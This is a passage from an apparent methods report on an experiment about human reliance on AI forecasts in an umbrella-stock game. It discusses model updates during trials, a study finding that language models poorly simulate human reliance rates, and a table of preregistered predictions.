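Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays the same during the trial. Prepared forecasts guarantee this, but a live chatbot may change when its developer updates it. A researcher who needs a live model should run all four versions of the experiment in the same weeks, save every answer and ask the model the same test questions each day. An update would still affect the groups differently, because people with delayed feedback would see its results later.

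### Simulated participants

Recruiting more than 3,000 people is expensive, so a researcher might want to use language models as simulated participants. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested this by repeating Rel-A.I., an earlier human study. In that study, 50 people saw the start of an AI's answer, with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The questions covered five subjects, including mathematics and law.

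Wang and Hu gave the same 90 questions to several open models and compared their choices with the published human results. The most accurate model, Mistral Small, missed the human reliance rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. For example, when the AI sounded certain about a mathematics question, people relied on it 90.1% of the time, while Mistral Small did so 43.2% of the time.

A simulation with the wrong overall rate could still be useful if it predicted the differences between conditions, but Mistral Small's predictions of differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points on average. Assuming no difference between subjects gives a smaller error of 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that two human studies of this size would differ by 3.5 points. An error of 8.3 points would make a 10-point effect in the umbrella game very hard to detect.

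The test doesn't prove that simulation can never work. Wang and Hu had no access to individual human choices, had to reconstruct which phrase went with which question, and tested none of the most advanced models. The test also involved single decisions without feedback, so even a good result would not have shown that models react to leftover stock or late results as people do. Simulated participants could still help find software errors and unclear instructions before the experiment starts.

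### Predictions to register in advance

The same rise or fall in reliance can have several causes. Before collecting data, the researcher should therefore publish which pattern would support which explanation:

| Explanation | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|
| Delay only postpones information | Delayed groups rely on the worse AI for about five orders longer, but match the others after the same number of results |
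| People learn less from late results | Delayed groups rely on the worse AI more, even after the same number of results |
| Keeping track of stock leaves less attention for forecasting | People whose stalls keep umbrellas request the AI's forecast more often and give it more weight, both before and after it gets worse |
| People fear being stuck with unsold stock | People whose stalls keep umbrellas give the AI less weight when its forecast is above past sales, but not when it is below |
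| People don't subtract all the leftover stock | People whose stalls keep umbrellas stock too much after visits with many left, even if they haven't looked at the AI's forecast |
| Leftover stock makes it harder to tell which forecast was bad | Delay raises reliance on the worse AI more when stalls keep umbrellas |

Failing to subtract leftover stock is an ordering error, not a form of reliance on AI. Participants could realistically make it, because Bloomfield and Kulp found that people adjusted their orders too little for the stock they already had. A researcher who looked only at total stock could mistake this error for overreliance on high forecasts.

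The plan should also state what result would count as evidence against an effect. If the delay effects with and without carry-over differ by 2 points and the 95% interval runs from −5 to 9, a 10-point difference is unlikely. If the interval runs from −12 to 16, the experiment was too small to rule out a difference that large.
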